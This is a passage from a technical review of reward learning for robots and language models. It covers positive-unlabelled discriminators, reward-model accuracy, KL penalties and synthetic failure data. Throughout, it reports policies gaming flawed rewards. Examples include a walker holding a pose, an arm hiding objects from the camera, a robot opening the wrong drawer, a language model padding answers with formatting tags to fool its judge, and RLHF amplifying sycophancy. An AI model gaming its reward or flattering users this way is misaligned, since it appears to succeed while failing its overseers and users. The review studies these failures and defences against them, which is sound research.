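| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, general protection only | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| Learned, TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Copying the demonstrations, which uses no reward, scored 181 and 129, so the memorised reward was much worse than no reward on the sliding task. SQIL uses the same constant rewards and works well, but its robot keeps practising with the current policy.

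ORIL sets η, the assumed proportion of successes, to 0.5 for every task. The researchers report that about a quarter of the manipulation recordings are successes. But each success had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration, and the numbers of demonstrations range from 161 to 298, which suggests success rates of about 32% to 60%. The PU loss still improved the results on both tasks, so it may work even when η is only a fairly rough estimate.

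### Treating attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil apply the same idea while the policy is still learning. In their method, positive-unlabelled reward learning (PURL), the demonstrations stay positive, but the agent's attempts count as a mixture of successes and failures. The discriminator minimises Kiryo and colleagues' risk estimate, including its floor at zero, with the attempts in place of the archive. The loss is −log D where the label is "success" and −log(1 − D) where it is "failure". (When their 2019 preprint writes this estimate out in terms of D, it swaps the expert and the agent by mistake. The 2020 conference version is correct.)

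This loss penalises a discriminator that relies on the lamp. Suppose the discriminator scores every demonstration 0.99 and every attempt 0.01. GAIL's loss is then close to its minimum. In the PU estimate, the average loss for the label "failure" is 0.01 on the attempts and 4.61 on the demonstrations. With η = 0.5, the estimated loss on failures is 0.01 − 2.30 = −2.29. Because this is below the floor, the next training step reverses direction, raising the attempts' scores and lowering the demonstrations' scores.

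Xu and Denil tested the method in simulation on three tasks, training a two-legged body to walk and a robot arm to lift a toy banana or stack a red block on a blue one. They used 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, and trained each method five times. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward. The discriminators saw only camera images, but the policies received positions and joint angles directly, so differences in the results reflect the rewards more than the policies' ability to interpret images.

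Agents trained with each method walked almost as well as the expert. On lifting, GAIL without altered images made no progress. The PU version learned much faster than GAIL with altered images and came close to the expert's performance. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The PU version did far better at its peak, though it never reached the maximum score.

To find out why, Xu and Denil tracked the discriminators' scores during the lifting task on demonstrations and failures that neither had trained on. Both discriminators rejected the failures throughout. The PU discriminator also kept accepting all the new demonstrations, but GAIL's accepted fewer and fewer of them as training went on, so its reward became too strict.

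### Rewards that are too generous

Xu and Denil also used PURL against the opposite error, in a setting with more information than positive examples. They trained an ordinary reward model on recordings labelled with the true reward, from policies at every stage from random movement to expert skill. Policies trained on this model found several ways to exploit it:

- The walking body held a walking pose without moving.
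- The arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view and dropped the banana, but the model went on giving a high reward.
- In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera.

A common defence is to train several reward models from different random starting points and use the lowest of their predictions. This helped at first on the walking task, but the policy soon got worse. Taking the lowest prediction helps only if at least one model gives a low score. All the models had learned from the same recordings, and none was reliable far from those recordings.

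PURL adds a discriminator that estimates where the reward model can be trusted. It is trained with the labelled recordings as positives and the agent's experience as unlabelled data. If the discriminator scores a state at 0.5 or below, the agent gets no reward there. With this filter, the policies matched those trained on the true reward in lifting and reached the best possible performance in stacking. A discriminator that treated all the agent's experience as unreliable overfitted, and the policies trained with it got worse over time. A positive here is a familiar state rather than a success, so the filter works much like one-class classification aided by unlabelled data.

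In a final test, Xu and Denil changed the shape of objects irrelevant to the task. These objects were 5 cm cubes in the demonstrations and labelled recordings but 4 by 4 by 8 cm blocks in the agent's environment, so shape alone was enough to tell the two sources apart. The PU methods beat their ordinary counterparts in both settings, and the filtered reward model still led to nearly optimal lifting.

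### The problem of a fixed η

PURL keeps η constant, although the share of successes among the attempts grows as the policy improves. Early in training, hardly any attempts succeed, so a value of 0.5 is much too high. The floor then keeps the discriminator from confidently classifying the attempts as failures, even though nearly all of them are. This may partly explain why the agent learned faster, since a less confident discriminator leaves more variation in the reward for the policy to learn from.

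Later on, η is too low. If the floor plays no part, the ideal discriminator for this loss is

D = η · ρ_expert / ρ_agent.

Suppose again that a share s of attempts succeed and look like the demonstrations, with s at least η. A success then scores η/s.

| Share of attempts that succeed | GAIL's score for a success | PU score, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

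Once every attempt succeeds, the PU loss with η = 0.5 becomes half of GAIL's loss, so the discriminator can again reduce its loss by relying on irrelevant details such as lamps. In practice this happens more slowly, because the discriminator also trains on older attempts, which include more failures. But Xu and Denil report that the PU version doesn't entirely prevent overfitting, and that its performance on lifting and stacking eventually levels off and declines. They suggest that the constantly changing data are responsible.

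Choosing η is also difficult. In the lifting task, a low value made the discriminator reject everything, a high value made it accept everything, and 0.5 gave both the best discriminator and the best policy. Xu and Denil searched for good values and settled on 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Such a search requires comparing the resulting policies by some measure of real success, which a user with only demonstrations doesn't have. Xu and Denil also found that the best value depends on the number of demonstrations. That number isn't directly connected to the true share of successes among the attempts, so η seems to partly control how sharply the discriminator can separate demonstrations from attempts.

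At the end of training on the lifting task, the discriminator classified about half of the agent's states as successes. Xu and Denil take this as a sign that it estimated the share correctly. But the loss pushes the discriminator towards accepting a share η of the attempts, so it might have accepted about half anyway. Its performance on the new demonstrations and failures is better evidence. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the loss also doesn't determine which attempts the discriminator accepts. That depends on which features are easiest for the network to learn.

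They suggest raising η on a schedule or estimating it continuously. A continuous estimate would face the same limit as any archive, because successes can't be distinguished in the data from failures that look the same. If the policy discovered a convincing near-miss, such as a drawer that stops at 50 mm, the estimate of η would rise and the reward would become more lenient when it should become stricter.

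Later work has mostly used PU learning where the mixture stays fixed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Domain-Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses it to pick out the recordings in an archive that come from the target environment, so η doesn't change while the policy trains. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) uses it to learn skills from a few expert demonstrations and a larger collection of cheaper ones. Wu and colleagues' 2026 reward model does change along with the policy, but they record whether each rollout succeeded, so they don't need η. Xu and Denil also derived a version of their loss that adds some labelled failures to the demonstrations and unlabelled attempts, but it still requires a value for η, and they didn't test it.

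## Why can an accurate reward model still teach the wrong behaviour?

Laboratories usually test a reward model on attempts they have already recorded. Suppose the model judges 99% of these correctly and scores the other 1%, all failures, as successes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training a policy on the scores can make those failures far more common. Accuracy on recorded attempts therefore limits the harm only if something also limits how much more common each failure can become.

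### How scores change behaviour

The usual limit is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let π₀ be the starting policy, π the new one and r the learned reward. Training maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π/π₀)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. A large β keeps the policy close to its start. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

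−β · E_π[ log( π / (π₀ · exp(r/β)) ) ],

which is highest when π is proportional to the expression below it. For any outcome x,

new probability of x = old probability of x · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows which way it pushes.

A robot opens the requested drawer in 17.2% of attempts, opens the wrong one in 14.1% and fails in some other way in 68.7%. Suppose a reward model scores these outcomes 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20. Multiplying each rate by e^(score/β), with β = 0.5, gives weights of 0.172 × e^1.6 ≈ 0.852, 0.141 × e^1.5 ≈ 0.632 and 0.687 × e^0.4 ≈ 1.025. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new rates of about 34%, 25% and 41%. The wrong drawer now opens almost twice as often as before, even though the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly.

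This happens because both scores are far above 0.38, the average for all attempts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. Under strong optimisation, the result depends more on which outcome scores highest. The table shows what happens as β falls, first with the scores above and then with the scores for success and the wrong drawer swapped.

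| β | Success / wrong drawer, scores 0.80 / 0.75 | Success / wrong drawer, scores 0.75 / 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% / 14% | 17% / 14% |
| 0.5 | 34% / 25% | 31% / 28% |
| 0.1 | 66% / 33% | 42% / 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 9% / 91% |

At β = 0.5, the two columns are nearly the same, so a rising success rate doesn't show which situation the robot is in. When the scores are swapped, the success rate keeps rising for a while and then collapses.

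Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough. They also prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. If 1% of answers are false positives with the highest possible score, the reward model will pick a false positive from 100 answers about 63% of the time.

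### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues measured this effect on the drawer task. The upper drawer starts partly open, and they count a wrong-object failure when the robot opens it at least roughly 20 mm further without completing the task. They trained the same starting policy separately on Robometer and on RoboReward-8B, two models that score video frames against an instruction. As a control, they trained it on the simulator's own measure of how far the requested drawer had opened. The table gives the percentage-point change from the starting rates of 17.2% and 14.1%, over 512 test attempts per policy.

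| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, even though the training appeared to work when judged by success rate alone. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

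To find where the new failures come from, Luo and colleagues used a second starting policy, on a different cabinet layout, and compared matching attempts before and after five Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, sometimes the wrong one.

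The effect carried over to a physical robot arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

Robometer and RoboReward were both trained on data that included failures. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward model's training covers one kind of failure poorly. It doesn't measure the effect of training on successes alone.

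### Why the accuracy test passed

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, meaning it had an 85% chance of scoring a random success above a random failure. When only failures involving the wrong object were counted, its AUROC was 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

The overall figure is a weighted average. The 512 attempts included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, for which the AUROC was 0.914, so

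0.850 ≈ (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914.

Easy failures make up 83% of the comparison, so the overall accuracy can hide errors on the difficult ones. The easy failures also lower the average score. Difficult failures then score above average, so training makes them more frequent. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

The researchers rescored old recordings with new instructions to test whether Robometer distinguished the drawers. With the instruction "Pick up the cup", drawer openings scored almost zero. But when the instruction asked for the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, and wrong-object attempts, which had opened the top drawer, scored 0.60. Robometer's scores depended on the type of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. Subtracting the score under the top-drawer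 instruction from the score under the middle-drawer instruction didn't help, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, that reward models with similar average accuracy could lead to quite different policies. They built ten reward models for language by flipping different shares of the training labels. They then treated each in turn as the true reward, trained policies on the others and compared the policies' results with the models' accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that the orderings agreed completely.

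Accuracy predicted reinforcement learning results more closely when the better answer in each test pair came from near the top of the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. If a reward is wrong mainly about the highest-scoring answers, a policy can look acceptable while it stays near its starting point, then get much worse as it moves away. A better test set helps, but may not be enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predict best-of-N results, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the policy and reward model come from the same base model.

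### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the attempts with the reward model.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to increase if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they can replace.

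In the second task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a second cube. The starting policy chooses between the cubes mostly by position, so a policy that learns to prefer one position replaces correct stacks with wrong ones. The check therefore has to compare wrong stacks with correct stacks rather than with all attempts.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position. When a wrong cube of nearly the same red as the target was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would produce more wrong stacks. They predicted no increase if the two cubes swapped places, or if training also included scenes with a blue wrong cube, which made the colour difference matter more. After training, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first case. In the other two, wrong stacks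 fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%.

These results also show that the check could go wrong if it compared a behaviour's score with the average over all attempts. With the target in the second position, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and the average attempt scored 0.34, so that comparison would have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared. The person running the check has to know which behaviour the policy will replace and with what, which the researchers learned by swapping the cubes.

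The check's prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For a reward based on simulator labels, the formula predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the real gain was about 16. The check can also miss new failures that training creates, because if the starting policy never produces a failure, its frequency is zero, and zero times any weight is still zero.

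The check needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 attempts in a training run. If it predicts a problem, developers can change the reward before training starts.

### Putting the other drawers back

The researchers' fix removes the credit the robot gets for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the recorded states, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the images again. Robometer then scores these altered images. If the robot wrongly opened only the upper drawer, the altered images show that drawer still closed.

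On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the rate of wrong-object failures was 10.8%.

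Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule took the reward away from nearly all of them.

The repair needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can move objects back. It also works only for failures that involve an unnamed object. If the middle drawer stops at 50 mm, the altered images still show it at 50 mm, so the repair doesn't help.

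### Staying near the starting policy

The most common general defence is a penalty on departure from the starting policy, but the formula shows that this slows the growth of every outcome that scores well, whether or not the score is correct. In the Robometer runs from the second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after ten rounds of training. After forty rounds, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Stopping after ten rounds would have prevented most of the new failures, but also most of the new successes.

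*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a limit on the KL divergence guarantees few exploits only if the limit is small and the starting policy rarely produces them. For example, if a failure rate starts at 1%, a limit of 0.02 lets it grow to at most about 3.6%, but a limit of 2 lets it reach 58%. The starting policy in the drawer task already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts.

Small reported divergences can also be misleading. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions earned steadily more reward between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The reported divergence stayed below 0.01, but a drop in accuracy that large would need a divergence of about 0.06 over whole answers, so the reported figure is probably an average over single tokens (pieces of words).

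Penalizing distance from a safe starting policy may rule out the best policy as well as the exploit. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited a flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. It tested whether any penalty weight would rank the third policy above the other two. With two kinds of policy, two measures of distance and ten random seeds for each combination, a suitable weight existed in only 42 of the 160 cases. In the rest, any penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the policy trained on the true reward.

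Even so, a penalty is often much better than none. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on school mathematics, using another small model to judge the answers. The table shows accuracy for the larger of the two trained models, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct answers |
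|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty, their own method, doesn't limit how far the policy can move, but discourages it from settling where a small change in the policy would change the reward sharply. The reasoning is that real quality seldom jumps between nearly identical answers, so a narrow peak in the score is probably an error. In the experiments without a penalty, the smaller model exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and formatting tags.

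Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a broad, flat error. Robometer may well have this kind of error, since it gives high scores to openings of the wrong drawer in general, not just to a few odd images. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* objects more generally that the gradient penalty depends only on the judge's rewards, so it would stay the same if the correct and incorrect answers changed places.

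### Lowering uncertain scores

Another defence is pessimism, which lowers a score when the reward model is unsure of it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how much to lower it. Given a range of plausible rewards r for an answer, the policy should train on

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose four reward models give an answer 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.74. The formula gives 0.61 for β = 0.5 and 0.26 for β = 0.1. As β grows, the result approaches the average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. Two common rules for combining reward models, taking the average and taking the minimum, are therefore the two extremes of one formula. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-N sampling, subtracting a multiple of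 an uncertainty estimate from each score.

All these corrections depend on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. If all five models give the wrong drawer 0.75, the formula also gives 0.75. Xu and Denil's group of reward models failed this way. Robometer and RoboReward-8B also made the same error, each scoring wrong-object failures well above its own average. A measure of how unusual an outcome is would be unlikely to flag something the starting policy does in one attempt out of seven.

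Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model instead. They repeatedly have the current reward model pick the best of 64 answers, then adjust it to reduce the winners' advantage over ordinary answers while ensuring it still predicts which answers people preferred in the original data. They tested the method with small models on summaries of online posts, measuring how often another language model preferred the policy's summary to a human one.

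| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward made the penalty unnecessary and let the policy move much further from its starting point, with a divergence of 114 instead of 9. But the best result with the pessimistic reward was only slightly better than the best result with the ordinary reward and a penalty.

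This method relies on comparisons between better and worse answers to keep the reward model from scoring good answers too low. With only positive examples, nothing would prevent low scores for good answers outside those examples, so the reward could become too strict, as GAIL's can.

### New labels during training

The most direct defence is to label the current policy's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this with small language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, a larger model judged the answers in place of humans, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

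The gap between the learned and the true reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, partly because long training had made their answers less varied, leaving few alternatives for a better reward to reinforce.

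Some methods try to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes, without collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* periodically retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. This clearly improved summaries and chatbot answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the policy's latest unlabelled answers, and reports faster training. But reweighting can't supply examples of a failure that is missing from the old data, and unlabelled answers don't show which ones are bad.

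Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that a modest number of relevant labels can help a lot. They trained a simple success classifier on 384 labelled attempts, including some by policies that had already trained on learned rewards. From the second starting policy, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.2 points, although the margin of error for that decrease includes zero. Training on Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's worked no better than using the classifier alone.

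## Can invented failures replace real ones in robot reward models?

One laboratory can label a few hundred attempts at a single task, but a reward model meant for many robots and tasks needs failures from all of them. Large collections such as Open X-Embodiment contain almost entirely successes. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, a newer collection, RoboMIND, includes only about 5,000 failures.

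Early success classifiers used the robot's own movements as negatives, which requires running the robot. Researchers now often make synthetic negatives from existing videos of successes instead, by playing a video backwards, pairing it with a different instruction or cutting it short.

### Playing a success backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to estimate how far a task has progressed. In a successful video with T frames, frame t gets the target t/T. A model trained only on such videos may give high rewards to failures, because progress never stops or reverses in those videos.

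To produce a reversal, the program picks a frame i, plays the video up to that point and then plays some of the frames backwards. The target for the t-th rewound frame is

(i − t)/T.

Suppose a 100-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup. If the program plays the first 60 frames and then rewinds 20, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. Rewinding from the moment of the grasp makes it look as if the robot grasped the cup and then lost its grip. Training also includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, with a target of zero for every frame.

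Later frames usually have higher targets, so a network could estimate a frame's target from its position alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark the position of only the first frame.

They acknowledge that some rewound videos are physically impossible, but argue that this does no harm because the robot will never produce them. Real failures, however, may not look enough like rewound ones. A video of a robot lifting a cup, played backwards, shows the gripper lowering the cup to the table and letting go. When a robot drops a cup, the cup falls while the gripper stays in the air. The survey makes a similar objection, that a real setback unfolds forwards in time.

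ReWiND needed only about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. On new tasks, it did about twice as well as the baselines in simulation, and it improved the starting policy of a real two-armed robot fivefold. But the robot also received a bonus whenever a person confirmed success. Zhang and colleagues couldn't replace the person with a threshold on the learned reward, because the range of rewards varied from one new task to another.

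### From one demonstration to several failures

Lee and colleagues use the other two edits to train RoboReward, which takes a whole attempt as input and grades how it ends from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small change, 3 good progress with a major requirement missed, 4 a single minor requirement missed, and 5 complete success.

Suppose a demonstration shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. With its own instruction, the video gets a 5. The pipeline then works as follows:

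1. A small language model corrects the spelling and grammar of the instruction without changing its meaning.
2. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. GPT-5 mini plans four other tasks, one for each grade from 1 to 4, that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all.
4. The small model writes an instruction for each. "Place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper. "Clean the pot on the stove" earns none.
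5. Separately, the program cuts the video at an early, a middle and a late point and keeps the original instruction. One clip might end with the pepper still in the air above the pot.
6. GPT-5 mini checks each video, instruction and grade against the scale, and the program discards those that don't match.

Lee and colleagues add recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score the results. The recordings include real failures, but they all come from one type of robot setup, DROID. The full training set has 45,072 examples. The test set has 2,831, all with task descriptions the model didn't see in training, and a person checked every grade in it.

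### What the synthetic negatives added

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each edit by training their smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, on three data mixtures. The table gives the mean error, which is the average distance between the predicted and correct grades.

| Training data | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
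| Everything except clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training without synthetic negatives made the model worse than no training at all, even though the training data still included RoboArena's real failures. A likely reason is that every Open X-Embodiment video then had a grade of 5, so the model could fit the data by giving a 5 to any video that looked like those.

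On RoboArena's recordings, however, which include real failures, the model did about as well without invented failures in its training data as with them. The overall figure weights 23 data sources equally, and in 22 of them the failures came from the same pipeline as the training failures. Most of the improvement therefore shows that a model trained on invented failures can recognise other invented failures on new tasks.

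Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from one platform are not enough for a general model. The results support this, but the test contains no real failures from other platforms, where invented failures might have helped. Lee and colleagues also didn't train a model without RoboArena, so the experiment can't show whether invented failures could replace real ones.

The robot experiments are better evidence that the finished model is useful. Lee and colleagues used the larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, to train a robot arm on two tasks. They compared it with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model that Google DeepMind trained for robotics, and with a person who judged every attempt. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

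| Reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The gains over the starting policy are too large to be luck in the trials, but the gap between RoboReward and the human judge is less certain. On the monkey task, the policy had 10 successes with RoboReward and 15 with the human judge, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

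In one attempt, the arm missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave it a perfect score. When the researchers asked Gemini for a description of the video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box. It had apparently filled in what usually happens when a robot reaches for a handle.

### The case for recording bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues argue that reliable reward models need recordings of real bad behaviour. They tested three models on RoboArena. They trained the first, ReWiND, on Open X-Embodiment. The second, GVL, prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score shuffled frames. The third, Robo-Dopamine, is a vision-language model that its developers had trained further to predict progress.

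RoboArena's evaluators scored two to six attempts at each of 723 tasks. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether the model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluators did. Random guessing would match the evaluators' order half the time.

The models agreed with people in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and was 52% to 62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

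Two recordings show this kind of error. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and set it down without touching a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In the other, a robot poured nuts towards a plate and spilled some beside it, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both cases the robot was still moving through the task in the usual order.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model:

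- Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference.
- Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the failures were easy to see. It didn't help with tool use.
- Adding a reward for each frame of the failed videos improved accuracy by about 10%, even on tool use and pouring.

Nobody had labelled the individual frames, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that matched the human evaluator's judgment of which attempt was better. They then used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. This let them produce a series of frame rewards from one human comparison.

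The test includes 427 pick-and-place tasks, but only 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks. If each tool-use task supplied one pair, 57% agreement would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Some tasks supplied more, but pairs from the same task are not independent. The examples in the prompt also came from the tasks under test, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks. Tian and colleagues didn't try synthetic failure videos in the prompt, so the experiment shows that seeing failures helps but doesn't establish whether they have to be real.

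Tian and colleagues consider the objection that vision-language models have already been trained on plenty of internet footage of accidents. They reply that such footage seldom shows robots and doesn't indicate how badly a person would rate the behaviour. Gemini's mistaken description of the closed drawer supports their reply, since even extra training on robotics data hadn't prevented the error. They also consider the objection that the models lack touch and sound, and answer that people can judge these attempts without measuring forces.

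They mainly ask laboratories and companies to keep data from the failures that already happen during testing and normal operation, not to cause accidents. They also want better simulators and video generators to produce synthetic failures, with recordings of real failures used to correct the simulators.

### Learning from comparisons

Even a laboratory that keeps its failed attempts has to decide how to label them. If a robot lifts a marker, drops it and reaches for it again, it isn't obvious how much progress each frame represents. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using comparisons. A failed attempt doesn't need a progress score if the model only has to learn that a successful attempt at the same task is better.

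Robometer is a vision-language model that predicts the progress at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. Its training loss is the sum of the losses for these three predictions. If the model assigns probability q to the first video being better, the comparison loss is −log q when the first video is better and −log(1 − q) when the second is. With q = 0.8, these losses are 0.22 and 1.61. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't just pick the longer one.

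The comparisons come from three sources:

- two attempts at the same task with different results, such as a demonstration and a recorded failure;
- two videos of different tasks, with an instruction that matches only one of them;
- a success and a partly or fully reversed version of it.

Someone still has to identify each recorded failure as a failure, but doesn't have to label the progress in each frame. Without progress labels, recorded failures affect the progress score only through the parts of the network that the three outputs share.

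Robometer's developers collected more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including failed and mediocre attempts. To measure the effect of the failures, they trained versions of the model with and without them and tested these versions on 976 new recordings from three institutions. In the table, "frame order" measures how closely the score rises with time in successful videos, and "ranking" measures how well the final scores order failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Both have a maximum of 1. The last column is the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures.

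| Training | Frame order | Ranking | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score doubles, but the frame-order score barely changes. Tests on successful videos alone would not have shown the improvement. The survey points out that a clock gets a perfect frame-order score without using the video.

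About two thirds of the improvement in ranking came from comparisons that needed no recorded failures. In a separate experiment on simulated tasks, recorded failures contributed more. The ranking score rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with comparisons, and to 0.92 with 1,929 failed attempts from the simulator. These failures also roughly doubled the training data, so part of the gain may have come from having more recordings.

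On a real robot, training with Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though its training included many mismatched instructions. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer also makes this kind of error, rewarding the robot for opening the wrong drawer.

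Robometer's developers warn that it may miss rare or subtle failures. It also can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the result is visible.

### Drops, wrong destinations and lost achievements

The November 2026 survey includes a larger test on real failures. Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of robots carrying out 52 tasks with learned policies, so the failures occurred naturally. Annotators marked the moments when the task state improved or worsened. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks the shelf over after about 20 seconds, which undoes all its progress. Of nine models compared on this video, five gave lower scores when the shelf fell, while two ended with higher scores than before.

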